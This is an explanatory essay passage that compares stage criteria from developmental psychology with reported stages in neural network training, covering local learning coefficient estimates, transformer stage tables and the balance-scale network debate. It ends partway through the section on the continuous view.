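# Do stages found in neural network training meet the psychological criteria for stages?

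## What psychologists require of a stage, and how training is observed

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to the numbers that determine its output. Researchers who record this process often measure some property of the network many times during training, look for points where the trend in the measurements changes, and treat the periods between those points as separate stages. Any procedure that divides a training run in this way is a segmentation, and the dividing points are stage boundaries.

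In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the training of a small language model into five periods, which they called developmental stages. During the first, the model learned which pieces of text commonly follow which. By the fourth, it was forming an internal mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the same passage. They found no significant change associated with the fifth stage, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses the same five stages, also lists that stage's main changes as undetermined.

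Some researchers mean much less by "stage". In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), the "early", "middle" and "late" stages of training are names for successive saved copies of a model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses a much stronger sense, based on a theory that networks pass through transitions between "qualitatively distinct solutions".

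Developmental psychologists argued over the same distinction decades ago. Mounoud (1986), in *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods*, asked whether the steps in acquiring a new behaviour come from an arbitrary partitioning or reflect qualitative changes. In the strict sense, a stage differs in kind from the periods before and after it, not just in amount. Dividing a process into periods does not by itself establish such a difference. Psychologists worked out in some detail what further evidence is needed, and researchers can look for the same evidence in a training run.

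### The criteria and where they come from

The psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking passes through four stages: sensorimotor (from birth to age 2), preoperational (to 6 or 7), concrete operational (to 11 or 12) and formal operational (from then on). Kazmerski explains in *Does Cognitive Development Progress Through Distinct Stages?* (2020) that by a stage Piaget meant a period when a child reasons in a similar way about many problems that look different.

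Piaget denied that stages were "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker", and in 1960 he set out a programme for showing that they were real. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, sorted the programme into five criteria and criticised each one. Invariant sequence requires the behaviours of the stages to appear in the same order in every child. Cognitive structure requires each stage to have its own organised set of mental operations, which should account for the child's performance on all the tasks of that stage. Integration requires each stage to absorb the one before; Lancaster University's *Piaget's stage theory* describes the major achievement of one period as the necessary starting condition for the next. Consolidation requires each stage to complete what earlier stages began and prepare the one that follows. Equilibration, the vaguest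 of the five, treats stages as successive levels of balance, each more stable than the last. Brainerd took it to imply that new skills should arrive in spurts, with quieter periods between them.

The American psychologist John Flavell gave a shorter list in a 1971 article, *Stage-related properties of cognitive development*: structures, qualitative change, abruptness and concurrence. The two lists overlap a good deal, and five criteria cover both. Piaget's integration and consolidation do not need separate criteria because, as Brainerd argued, they lead to the same kind of prediction as invariant sequence. The testable part of equilibration is the prediction of spurts, which falls under abruptness.

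Qualitative change is a change in how a child does a task, rather than in how well or how often. The standard example is conservation of liquid. An experimenter shows a child two similar glasses with equal amounts of water, pours one into a glass of a different shape, and asks whether one glass now has more. According to a Macmillan textbook, young children are unshakable in their belief that the taller column has more, and a year or two later they are just as unshakable in their belief that the amounts are equal. The older child has stopped judging the amount by height, which is different from estimating height more accurately.

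Abruptness means the transition is short compared with the periods on either side of it. If someone hides a toy under an opaque cover, infants younger than nine months usually don't try to get it back, although they readily retrieve a toy from under a clear cover. Toward the end of the first year, they switch quite quickly to reaching for the hidden toy. Van Der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), added other signs of a genuine jump, such as test scores that bunch at two levels.

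Concurrence means that different behaviours, or behaviours and internal structures, change at the same time. In the class inclusion problem, a bouquet contains six roses and four tulips, and the experimenter asks a child whether there are more roses or more flowers. Preschool children almost always answer "roses". If class inclusion and conservation belong to one stage, a child should start to get both right at about the same age.

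Structural coherence means that the parts of the system in a given stage form one organised whole and change together. In Piaget's most precise example, a snail is on a strip of cardboard, and the snail and the cardboard can each move toward or away from a line on the table. One can do four things to this arrangement: leave it alone, reverse the snail, reverse the cardboard, or reverse both. Doing any two of these in succession amounts to doing one of the four (reversing the snail and then reversing both leaves only the cardboard reversed), so the four operations form a mathematical group. Piaget found that children do not solve this problem, or various others with the same form, until adolescence. He concluded that the group was a mental structure of the formal operational stage.

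Brainerd objected that conservation problems, which children solve years earlier, fit the same group. In a commentary printed with Brainerd's article, the psychologist Thomas Berndt replied that a child can succeed at conservation with only one of the two reversals, whereas Piaget's adolescent structure requires using both together. The exchange matters for networks too, because a structure that someone finds in the task may not exist in the learner.

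Invariant order means that every learner goes through the stages in the same sequence, even if the timing differs. Piaget illustrated this by comparing children in Geneva with children in New Guinea. The order would still be invariant if one group grasped Euclidean geometry, which deals with lengths and angles, much later than the other, provided that every group first grasped topological ideas, such as whether a figure is open or closed.

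### Why general stages lost favour

The main difficulty was concurrence, the requirement that the skills of a stage appear at about the same time. *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983) reports that, by Piaget's own account, children do not conserve number before age 6 or 7, mass before 8, or weight before 10. Most children do not truly understand class inclusion until 9 or 10. These skills all belong to the concrete operational stage, yet they appear up to four years apart.

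Children also performed differently on tasks that seem to require the same ability. In one study that Gelman and Baillargeon review, 134 of 408 children could arrange a set of objects in order, but only 41 could put the objects back in order after the experimenter mixed them up. In another, thirteen children passed a class inclusion task before they conserved amount, twelve passed it afterwards, and thirteen passed both at the same time. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a fixed order, or with a single structure behind both skills.

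Gelman and Baillargeon add, in Piaget's defence, that he never claimed all the abilities of a stage emerge at exactly the same time, so weak correlations between tasks do not refute him outright. This seems right, but a stage theory predicts less the more unevenness it allows. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, concluded that children do not develop in stages as traditionally defined: their behaviour changes gradually, they develop at different rates in different domains, and different children develop in different ways. Morris and Thompson (2016) go further and call the fixed progression of stages a persistent myth.

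Fischer and Bullock kept a weaker notion of stages. They thought there were probably periods of large-scale reorganisation, which they called levels, when change is fast across many domains though not all. They also complained that researchers had rarely specified how large a qualitative change must be to count as a new level. Learning to add, for example, is a qualitative change, but nobody would call it a stage. In 1982, Flavell suspected that development might look more stage-like than many of his colleagues believed, if they knew how and where to look.

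Whether a skill seems to appear suddenly or gradually can depend on how researchers test it. In the hidden-toy task, 6-month-old infants will retrieve the toy if they wait no more than 2 seconds, and 7-month-olds if they wait no more than 4. The skill therefore seems to arrive quickly near the end of the first year if researchers test only a long wait, but grows month by month if they test a range of waits. Kazmerski says that whether development is continuous depends on how and how often you look. The same difficulty arises with neural networks.

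### What happens in a training run

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied has about 3 million of them, which is tiny by current standards. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

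The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

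A transformer's layers contain attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head gives more weight to some earlier positions than to others and carries information forward from them. Studies of training repeatedly discuss two kinds of head. A previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict that the token that followed it then will come next.

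Suppose a passage contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" then appears again. In the first layer, a previous-token head has already recorded at the position of "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the new "Ada" matches that record and raises the probability of "Lovelace". This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of the input to predict later parts better, without changing its parameters. Researchers commonly measure it by how much lower the loss is late in a passage than near the beginning.

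Hoogland and colleagues placed their boundaries using the local learning coefficient (LLC), not by looking for these heads. The LLC measures how degenerate the loss landscape is near the current parameters. Roughly, it is lower when there are more ways to change the parameters slightly without affecting the loss. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve, and put a boundary wherever the curve was momentarily flat. The boundaries fell at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. They checked what else had changed in each period only after placing the boundaries.

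Other segmentations rely more on judgment. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets stage boundaries partly by eye, based on changes in the network's circuits as well as in measured curves. Using only the peaks and troughs of the curves would have given one fewer intermediate stage.

### The criteria applied to a network

Showing qualitative change requires evidence that the network has adopted a new method, because its loss can also fall when it does the same thing more accurately. Hoogland and colleagues found some evidence of this kind by removing the positional embedding, the part of the input that encodes each token's place in the passage, and comparing the altered model's loss with the intact model's. The two losses diverged during the second stage, which suggests that the model had begun to depend on positional information it had made little use of before.

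Testing for abruptness requires comparing durations, but "stage" has two meanings here. Piaget uses it for a relatively long-lasting level of equilibrium. Hoogland and colleagues use it for a stretch of training over which the LLC rises or falls, and they place the boundaries where the LLC levels off. A psychologist might well call their stages transitions. It therefore makes more sense to test abruptness on the curve for a particular skill or component than on these boundaries, for example by comparing how long the induction heads took to form with the time before and after.

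Concurrence would mean that the change points of separate measurements fall closer together than expected by chance. Testing this requires locating the change in each curve and then calculating how often changes scattered independently over the run would fall that close. The measurements also have to be separate, because two scores that share most of their components will move together whatever the network does. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracks several properties of Pythia-1.4B, an openly available language model, over 19 checkpoints and reports that two of these properties shift within the same interval. This is the right kind of observation, but it is coarse, because two changes within one interval look simultaneous however many steps separate them.

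Structural coherence requires the parts of a network to depend on one another, so that blocking the development of one alters the development of the rest. Heads in different layers could change at the same time without meeting this requirement, because the same data pushed each of them separately. The induction mechanism is a small example of coherence, since the heads in the second layer depend on the output of the heads in the first. The claim that a whole network is organised this way at each stage is much stronger.

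To show invariant order, researchers have to repeat the training run with different seeds, and preferably with different data and network sizes, and find the same sequence each time. Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions with other seeds, but they do not claim that transformers with other designs or data would develop the same way. A constant order is also weak evidence of stages when the later skill includes the earlier one, which was Brainerd's objection to many of Piaget's sequences.

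Training runs are only loosely comparable to children. Each run is one learner, so stages found in a single run are more like the results of a diary study of one child than those of a survey. Runs with different random seeds are the closest equivalent to a sample of children, but they usually share a design and training data, which gives them more in common than any two children have.

In another respect, networks are easier to study than children. Piaget had to infer mental structures from behaviour, and Brainerd complained that nobody could measure the causes of a stage separately from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Researchers can read a network's parameters and attention patterns directly at any checkpoint, and can remove a component to see what depends on it.

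A network's development is measured in training steps rather than age, and researchers often space their checkpoints so that the step count roughly doubles from one to the next. *The Ignition Index* (2026) follows one measure of how information becomes readable across a model's layers, using 19 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000. In Pythia-410M, a smaller relative of the model above, a change-point detection algorithm found a break at step 256, with the average of the measure rising from 39.57 before it to 66.02 after. The change looks abrupt when counted in checkpoints because it takes only one of the 18 intervals, but that interval runs from step 128 to step 256, which is as long as all the training before it.

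## The case that training has real stages

The most developed argument for real stages comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand what is inside a network by studying how it formed. Its main researchers include Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and Daniel Murfet. They start from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this type. Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner using such a model can switch suddenly from one kind of solution to another as it sees more data. If ordinary training is enough like Bayesian learning, a network should also pass through a series of distinct solutions, which would be stages in something close to the psychologists' sense.

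The argument depends on being able to tell one solution from another without knowing in advance what the network is doing. The local learning coefficient is supposed to make this possible.

### Measuring degeneracy

Take a parameter setting w* where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of that minimum. Call the volume they fill V(ε). The volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the rate at which it does so:

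V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number that affects only the slowly changing logarithm, and m equals 1 in the examples that follow.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss near the minimum is w₁² + w₂². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to the first power of ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ instead, it is much flatter near the minimum. Each parameter can move by about ε^(1/4), so the area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 removes 99% of the disc but only 90% of the quartic region.

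*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives another simple case, the loss (w₁ + w₂)². An increase in one parameter can cancel a decrease in the other, so the low-loss settings form a long strip, and λ is again 1/2 even though there are two parameters.

Steepness alone does not change λ. With a loss of 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but the ellipse shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1. It is more useful to think of λ as a weighted count of the parameters the solution depends on. A direction where the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2, a quartic direction adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing. A higher LLC therefore means a more complex solution.

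Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers estimate λ by sampling, using a method from Edmund Lau and colleagues. A program starts at a checkpoint w* and takes a random walk through nearby settings. Each step moves a little downhill in loss, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back toward w*. In the long run, the walk visits each setting w with a frequency proportional to

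exp( −nβ · ℓ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

where ℓ is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the walk favours low loss, and γ sets how strongly it stays near the checkpoint. The estimate compares the average loss along the walk with the loss at the start:

λ̂ = nβ × [ average of ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*) ]

In a degenerate landscape, the walk easily reaches other settings with low loss, so the average rises little and the estimate is low. For the 3-million-parameter language model, nβ was 21.7, so an average rise of 1 in the loss would give an estimate of 21.7. The researchers ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint. The walks took about 200 hours on a single graphics processor, while training the model took about 6 hours.

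The definition applies only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. In principle, the walk could wander downhill and give a meaningless answer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), the published version of the study described in the previous section. They got stable estimates throughout training when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough, but they call a theoretical explanation an open problem.

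### Why a Bayesian learner should jump

A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive. After n samples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nℓ(w)). The probability of a region of settings is the sum of the probabilities in it, and the region's free energy F is the negative logarithm of that sum. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has the highest probability.

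A rough calculation shows where the LLC comes in. Let L be the lowest loss in the region. A setting whose loss is higher than L by much more than 1/n gets a negligible weight, because the exponential suppresses it. What remains is the volume of settings within about 1/n of the minimum, and by the formula above that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The total weight is then about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives

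F ≈ nL + λ log n

plus smaller terms. This is Watanabe's free energy formula. The first part penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give the second part another meaning: for a model that can represent the data exactly, λ log n is roughly the extra message length needed to communicate the data by first describing a solution precisely enough.

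With few samples the complexity penalty can dominate, but n grows much faster than log n, so accuracy eventually wins. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.48 and λ = 40. Leaving out the smaller terms, the log odds in favour of B are

0.02n − 30 log n

At 1,000 samples the log odds in favour of B are about −187, so the learner gives practically no probability to B even though B is more accurate. At 20,000 samples they are about +103, and the learner gives practically no probability to A. The two are level near n = 14,400. Between about 14,080 and 14,640 samples, an increase of about 4% in n, the log odds rise from −5 to +5, or from 148 to 1 against B to 148 to 1 in favour of it.

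The theory appeals to people who believe in stages because the preferred solution is replaced within a short period, even though data arrive at a constant rate and nothing outside the learner changes. At the crossing point, the learner is divided between the two solutions and does not pass through a blend of them.

The example does assume that A and B are the only candidates. If there were a long series of solutions between them, each slightly more accurate and slightly more complex than the last, the learner could move through them and its average loss and λ would change smoothly. The formula predicts which solution the learner will use at a given n, but researchers have to find out for each network how many distinct solutions it has and how far apart they are.

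### Small autoencoders

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network simple enough that they could list many of its solutions. It was an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it. In the main experiments, the input was six numbers, only one of them nonzero at a time, and the narrow layer had two units.

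Because there are only two units, the weights for each input can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The researchers proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network has no useful code for the sixth input. In the hexagon solution, all six inputs have an arrow. The difference between these two encodings is visible without the LLC.

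They calculated a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7 for the pentagon, and a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5 for the hexagon. The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free (two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias), and each adds 1/2 to λ. With a constant added for the prior probability of each solution, the free energy formula puts the crossing at n = 601. They then sampled from the Bayesian learner's actual distribution for datasets of different sizes, and the change from pentagons to hexagons came at dataset sizes between 600 and 700.

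That is an impressive prediction, given that the formula is strictly valid only as n becomes very large. But the change was much less sudden than in the example with A and B. On Chen and colleagues' figures, the log odds rise from −5 at about 310 samples to +5 at about 870, so the sample nearly triples during the transition. This is mainly because the two solutions differ by only 1.5 in λ, compared with 30 in the example. A Bayesian phase transition can be quite gradual if the solutions are similar in complexity.

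The researchers also trained the autoencoder in the ordinary way, starting it near a high-loss solution with four corners to make it more likely to pass through several others. The loss stayed level for long periods, at values that matched the solutions on their list, and then dropped. At each drop, the arrangement of the arrows changed, for example from a square to a pentagon in one run, and the estimated LLC rose. Chen and colleagues call the loss and LLC curves "opposing staircases". This result gave rise to the idea that a jump in the LLC marks a change in how a network encodes its data.

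They proposed that each transition seen in ordinary training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their analysis supported it for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. They also say that the two kinds of transition are not necessarily connected. The change from pentagon to hexagon, which the theory predicted well for the Bayesian learner, never occurred in their ordinary training runs. The two solutions may be too far apart, or the barrier between them too high, for small steps to get from one to the other.

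Another difference is that the transition in the Bayesian case happens because n increases, whereas n was constant during the transitions in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They trained their autoencoders on the same 1,000 examples thousands of times.

### Five stages in each of two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the idea to two transformers, for which nobody has a list of solutions to compare with. They expected changes in larger models to be more gradual than in the autoencoders, but still separated by brief pauses when the network has settled near one solution, so they put the stage boundaries at plateaus in the LLC curve. The exact positions depend on checkpoint spacing and a few settings, such as how much to smooth the curve.

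The language model was a two-layer transformer trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The researchers labelled its stages LM1 to LM5.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens; uses position |
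| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The evidence for LM1 is particularly clear. The researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, and measured how far the model's predictions were from those frequencies, which are the best predictions possible from a single token. The gap was smallest around the end of LM1, when the model was only 0.3 above the best possible score (in the same units as the loss). After that, the model's predictions moved away from those frequencies.

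For LM2, they compared the model's loss on the last token of 1,000 common short sequences with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model improved much more on the common sequences. For LM4, they measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In-context learning improved as the induction heads formed.

They also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form the two-layer induction mechanism. It came closest to matching the two-token frequencies, and began to use position, at step 900, the same checkpoint as the larger model. This suggests a real turning point in learning this data. However, step 900 was the second boundary in the one-layer model's LLC curve, because the LLC had already peaked at around step 400 and then fallen. The researchers did not closely investigate why.

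The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned a form of linear regression. In each passage, a program chose four numbers as weights and gave the network up to eight examples. Each example had four inputs and an output, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The network had to predict each output, so it needed to work out the weights from the earlier examples. Training lasted 500,000 steps.

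| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts close to zero whatever the input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same loss of weights spreads to earlier layers |
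| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Predicting zero is the best possible answer for a network that ignores the earlier examples, because the secret weights average out to zero. LR1 therefore resembles LM1, since both networks first learned the best strategy that doesn't use context and only later learned to use context. The similarity between two such different tasks is one of the better reasons to think the stages reflect something about learning.

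The loss hardly moved in LR3 and LR4, but the LLC fell by 56 over the two stages. A large share of the weights in the network's final normalisation layer, which rescales the internal signals before the output, went to zero, although nothing in the training procedure explicitly rewarded small weights. The network's output ended up depending on only a few internal dimensions. Supporters of the stage view see the LLC's main advantage as detecting reorganisations like this one, which the loss curve doesn't show.

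Hoogland and colleagues also measured the curvature of the regression model's loss landscape, using standard statistics that depend mostly on the steepest directions. These showed only one of the four boundaries. They take this as evidence that the LLC is sensitive to degeneracy that ordinary curvature measures miss. This is plausible, since the final-layer changes fit the LLC curve well, but it also means that the number of stages depends on which property of the landscape one measures.

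LM5 and LR5 are a problem for the strong version of the view. LM5 takes up two thirds of the language model's training, and the loss fell almost twice as much during it as during LM3. If a plateau in the LLC marks the start of a new kind of organisation, something should have changed in kind during LM5. The researchers may have missed it, since they looked for bigram statistics, induction heads and other things known from earlier work, and they say that their list of changes is not exhaustive. Or the model may have been improving gradually at many things at once, and the final boundary may only mark the end of the previous change. The results are consistent with either explanation.

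### Stages in which the LLC falls

The free energy argument explains why a learner would move to a more complex solution if that lowers the loss, but not why both the loss and the LLC fell in stages LM3, LR3 and LR4.

Under the formula, if B has a lower loss than A and also a lower λ, then B has a lower free energy at every n above 1 (unless the smaller terms favour A). A Bayesian learner would therefore prefer B from the start and never switch from A to B. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a fall in λ at constant loss does reduce the free energy, so the direction of the change makes sense. But the theory does not explain why the network was at the more complex solution in the first place. They suggest that one of the differences between Bayesian learning and gradient training may be the reason, and call a full account of these stages an open problem.

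Possible ordinary explanations are that a network moving in small steps has to go through whatever lies in between, and that it may build a clumsy solution first and simplify it later. But these describe how gradient training moves, and the free energy formula does not describe movement. The theory that motivated the stage boundaries therefore does not predict LR4, the stage with the largest fall.

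### The gap between Bayesian theory and gradient training

Researchers who use the theory acknowledge the missing link themselves. Hoogland and colleagues call their use of the theory an analogy, say that the general connection is not yet understood, and leave a causal link between degeneracy and development to future work. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* calls the link between Bayesian learning and gradient training the primary theoretical gap, and *Patterning* (2026) describes the correspondence as "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

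*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) compares singular learning theory to a phase diagram in materials science, which shows whether ice or water is the preferred state at a given temperature but not how long a pond takes to freeze. Similarly, an equilibrium theory of training doesn't predict when an ability will appear or how quickly it will grow. This limits what the free energy argument can show about stages. It gives a reason to expect different solutions to be preferred at different times, but a network could still take a long time to get from one to the next.

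Defenders of the approach reply that one can use the theory to make predictions and then test them on networks trained in the ordinary way. *Influence Dynamics* does this for the influence of one training example on another, meaning how much the loss on the second would change if the first had counted for more. In the Bayesian version, influence depends on how the two losses vary together across the parameter settings that the learner considers plausible. When the learner is split between two solutions, with probabilities p and 1 − p, there is an extra contribution equal to

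p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

where each difference is between the two solutions. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p = 1/2, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition, and it can even change sign.

The researchers tested this on a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. At first, while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on a dog helped it learn about a sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow harder to learn. The influence peaked at about the times when the network's internal representations of the groups separated. The researchers found a similar pattern when they left the dog out of training and measured the effect on the other examples.

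They then trained a small language model and gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns, the kind that induction heads exploit. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more if it was applied when they were starting to form than if it was applied earlier. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence between curves, because the timing of an intervention affected the outcome. It shows that the model is especially ready to learn this skill during a certain period, but not that the rest of the model is in a corresponding stage.

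The Pythia results fit a sudden transition less well. Influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to change around step 128 but kept strengthening for roughly the next 30,000 steps before declining.

*Patterning* reports a similar test. The researchers used measurements based on the Bayesian theory to decide how to reweight the training data, and ordinary training then produced the predicted effects. In one case, they used the LLC to choose which of two algorithms a network would learn for checking whether parentheses balance. Such experiments make it more credible that the Bayesian picture applies at least partly to real training, although a successful intervention on one mechanism is far from a general theory of stages.

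### Extensions to larger models

The stage view would be more convincing if the method also worked on much larger models. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. They compared it with how far they could compress each model, for example by storing the parameters with fewer bits, before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC were harder to compress, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This comparison supports reading the LLC as a measure of complexity at this scale, which is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. However, the study did not use the LLC curves to divide training into stages, and a measure of complexity can change smoothly.

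Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling method worked poorly on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. When the pull toward the checkpoint had its usual strength, the random walk changed each weight by several times its own size, and the resulting network no longer made the same predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull. They therefore restricted the sampling to settings that preserved the model's predictions, and measured each of the model's 144 components separately at all 154 available checkpoints.

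They compared these measurements with a mechanism for matching brackets that they had identified independently, by altering components and seeing how the predictions changed. When removing a component began to matter more, the loss also tended to become more sensitive to that component's parameters. The median correlation between the two changes was 0.51, but much of it came from a trend shared by the whole model. The measure of sensitivity was also a form of curvature, which Hoogland and colleagues consider less informative than the LLC. The result supports a link between the shape of the landscape and what the network computes, but it gives little support to the claim that the link comes in stages, since Pythia-1B learned to match brackets only partially and gradually.

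*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the free energy formula to networks that learn by trial and error. It predicts that these networks will move in stages from simple strategies that earn far less than the best possible reward to complex ones that come closer to it.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested whether the LLC changes before a model gains a new ability. In a transformer with 405,000 parameters trained on tasks such as sorting and addition, the LLC changed at the same time as the model's behaviour. Another measure, the effective number of dimensions in the network's internal representations, changed before the model learned the harder tasks. The stage view requires only that the LLC and behaviour change together, so this result is not a problem for it. But researchers have mostly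 used the LLC to analyse runs whose main events they already knew about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point and notes that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition in advance.

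## The case that change is continuous and stages only describe it

Training changes a network's parameters in thousands of small steps. On the continuous view, the network's learning is also best described as gradual. A network or a child may behave in much the same way for a long time and then improve over a short period, and naming these periods can be useful. But on this view, the names only roughly describe a gradual process in which nothing switches from one kind of organisation to another.

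Psychologists tested this view in unusual detail when they argued over a small network that James McClelland had trained on one of Piaget's tasks. The dispute, which began around 1990, was one of the first about whether a trained network meets the criteria for stages.

### The balance scale

An experimenter puts identical weights on one peg on each arm of a balance scale, holds the scale still, and asks a child which side would go down, or whether the scale would balance. The correct method is to compare the torque on each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre. Three weights on the third peg would tip the scale against five on the first, because 3 × 3 is more than 5 × 1.

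In 1976, the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children solve these problems with one of four rules.

| Rule | How the child decides |
|---|---|
| I | Compares only the number of weights |
| II | Compares the number of weights, and looks at distance only if the numbers are equal |
| III | Considers both, but guesses or muddles through if they favour different sides |
| IV | Compares the torques |

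McClelland and Jenkins (1991) report in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* that about 90% of the children Siegler tested fitted one of the rules. A child fitted a rule if fewer than four of their answers to 24 problems differed from the rule's predictions. Children up to about 6 or 7 typically ignore distance, as in Rule I, while many college students have no explicit knowledge of torque.

In half of the 24 problems, one side had more weights and the other had the greater distance. A child who follows Rule II should get 16 problems right. A child who follows Rule III and picks one of the three possible answers at random whenever weight and distance conflict should also get 16 right on average. The task is well suited to looking for qualitative change because the pattern of errors would distinguish these children even though the total score would not. However, the rules are at most stages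 of a single skill, since a child may use Rule III on one of Siegler's tasks and Rule I on another.

### How a gradual learner can seem to follow rules

The network McClelland described in *Parallel distributed processing* (1989) contains no explicit rules. According to Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), it has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights and each possible distance on each side of the scale. The weight inputs connect to two hidden units and the distance inputs to two others. All four hidden units connect to two outputs, one for each side. The network has only 48 connections in total.

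The outputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers count a left output above 2/3 as "left side down", one below 1/3 as "right side down", and anything in between as "balance".

The training set contains all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one of five distances on each side. McClelland added nine extra copies of every problem in which the two distances are equal, so distance makes no difference in 1,250 of the 1,750 training problems. The network therefore learns to use weight first. Early in training, most of its answers fit Rule I, and later most fit Rule II. McClelland's choice of training data largely produced this order, but the network still had to learn to answer in ways that resemble each rule.

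The change looks stage-like partly because of how answers are scored. Suppose the weights are equal, the distance is greater on the left, and the left output rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.80 over 30 passes through the training data. The answer is scored as "balance" up to the 16th pass and "left side down" from the 17th, although the output rises by the same 0.01 each time. All-or-nothing scoring can also make smooth improvement in language models look sudden.

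Another reason is that the network has layers. Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row, with strengths u and v. Its effect on the output is uv, and the correct effect is 1. Gradient training changes each connection in proportion to the strength of the other:

du/dt = v(1 − uv)

dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

If both connections start at 0.01, neither can change quickly because the other is so weak. The product uv takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, then 2.2 units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. If both start at 0.0001, reaching 0.1 takes 8.1 units and the rise to 0.9 still takes 2.2. A small enough starting value can therefore make the transition arbitrarily short relative to the period before it, even though the connections follow the same smooth equations throughout. In McClelland's network, information about distance also has to pass through two sets of connections, so this effect probably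 contributes to the periods of little change.

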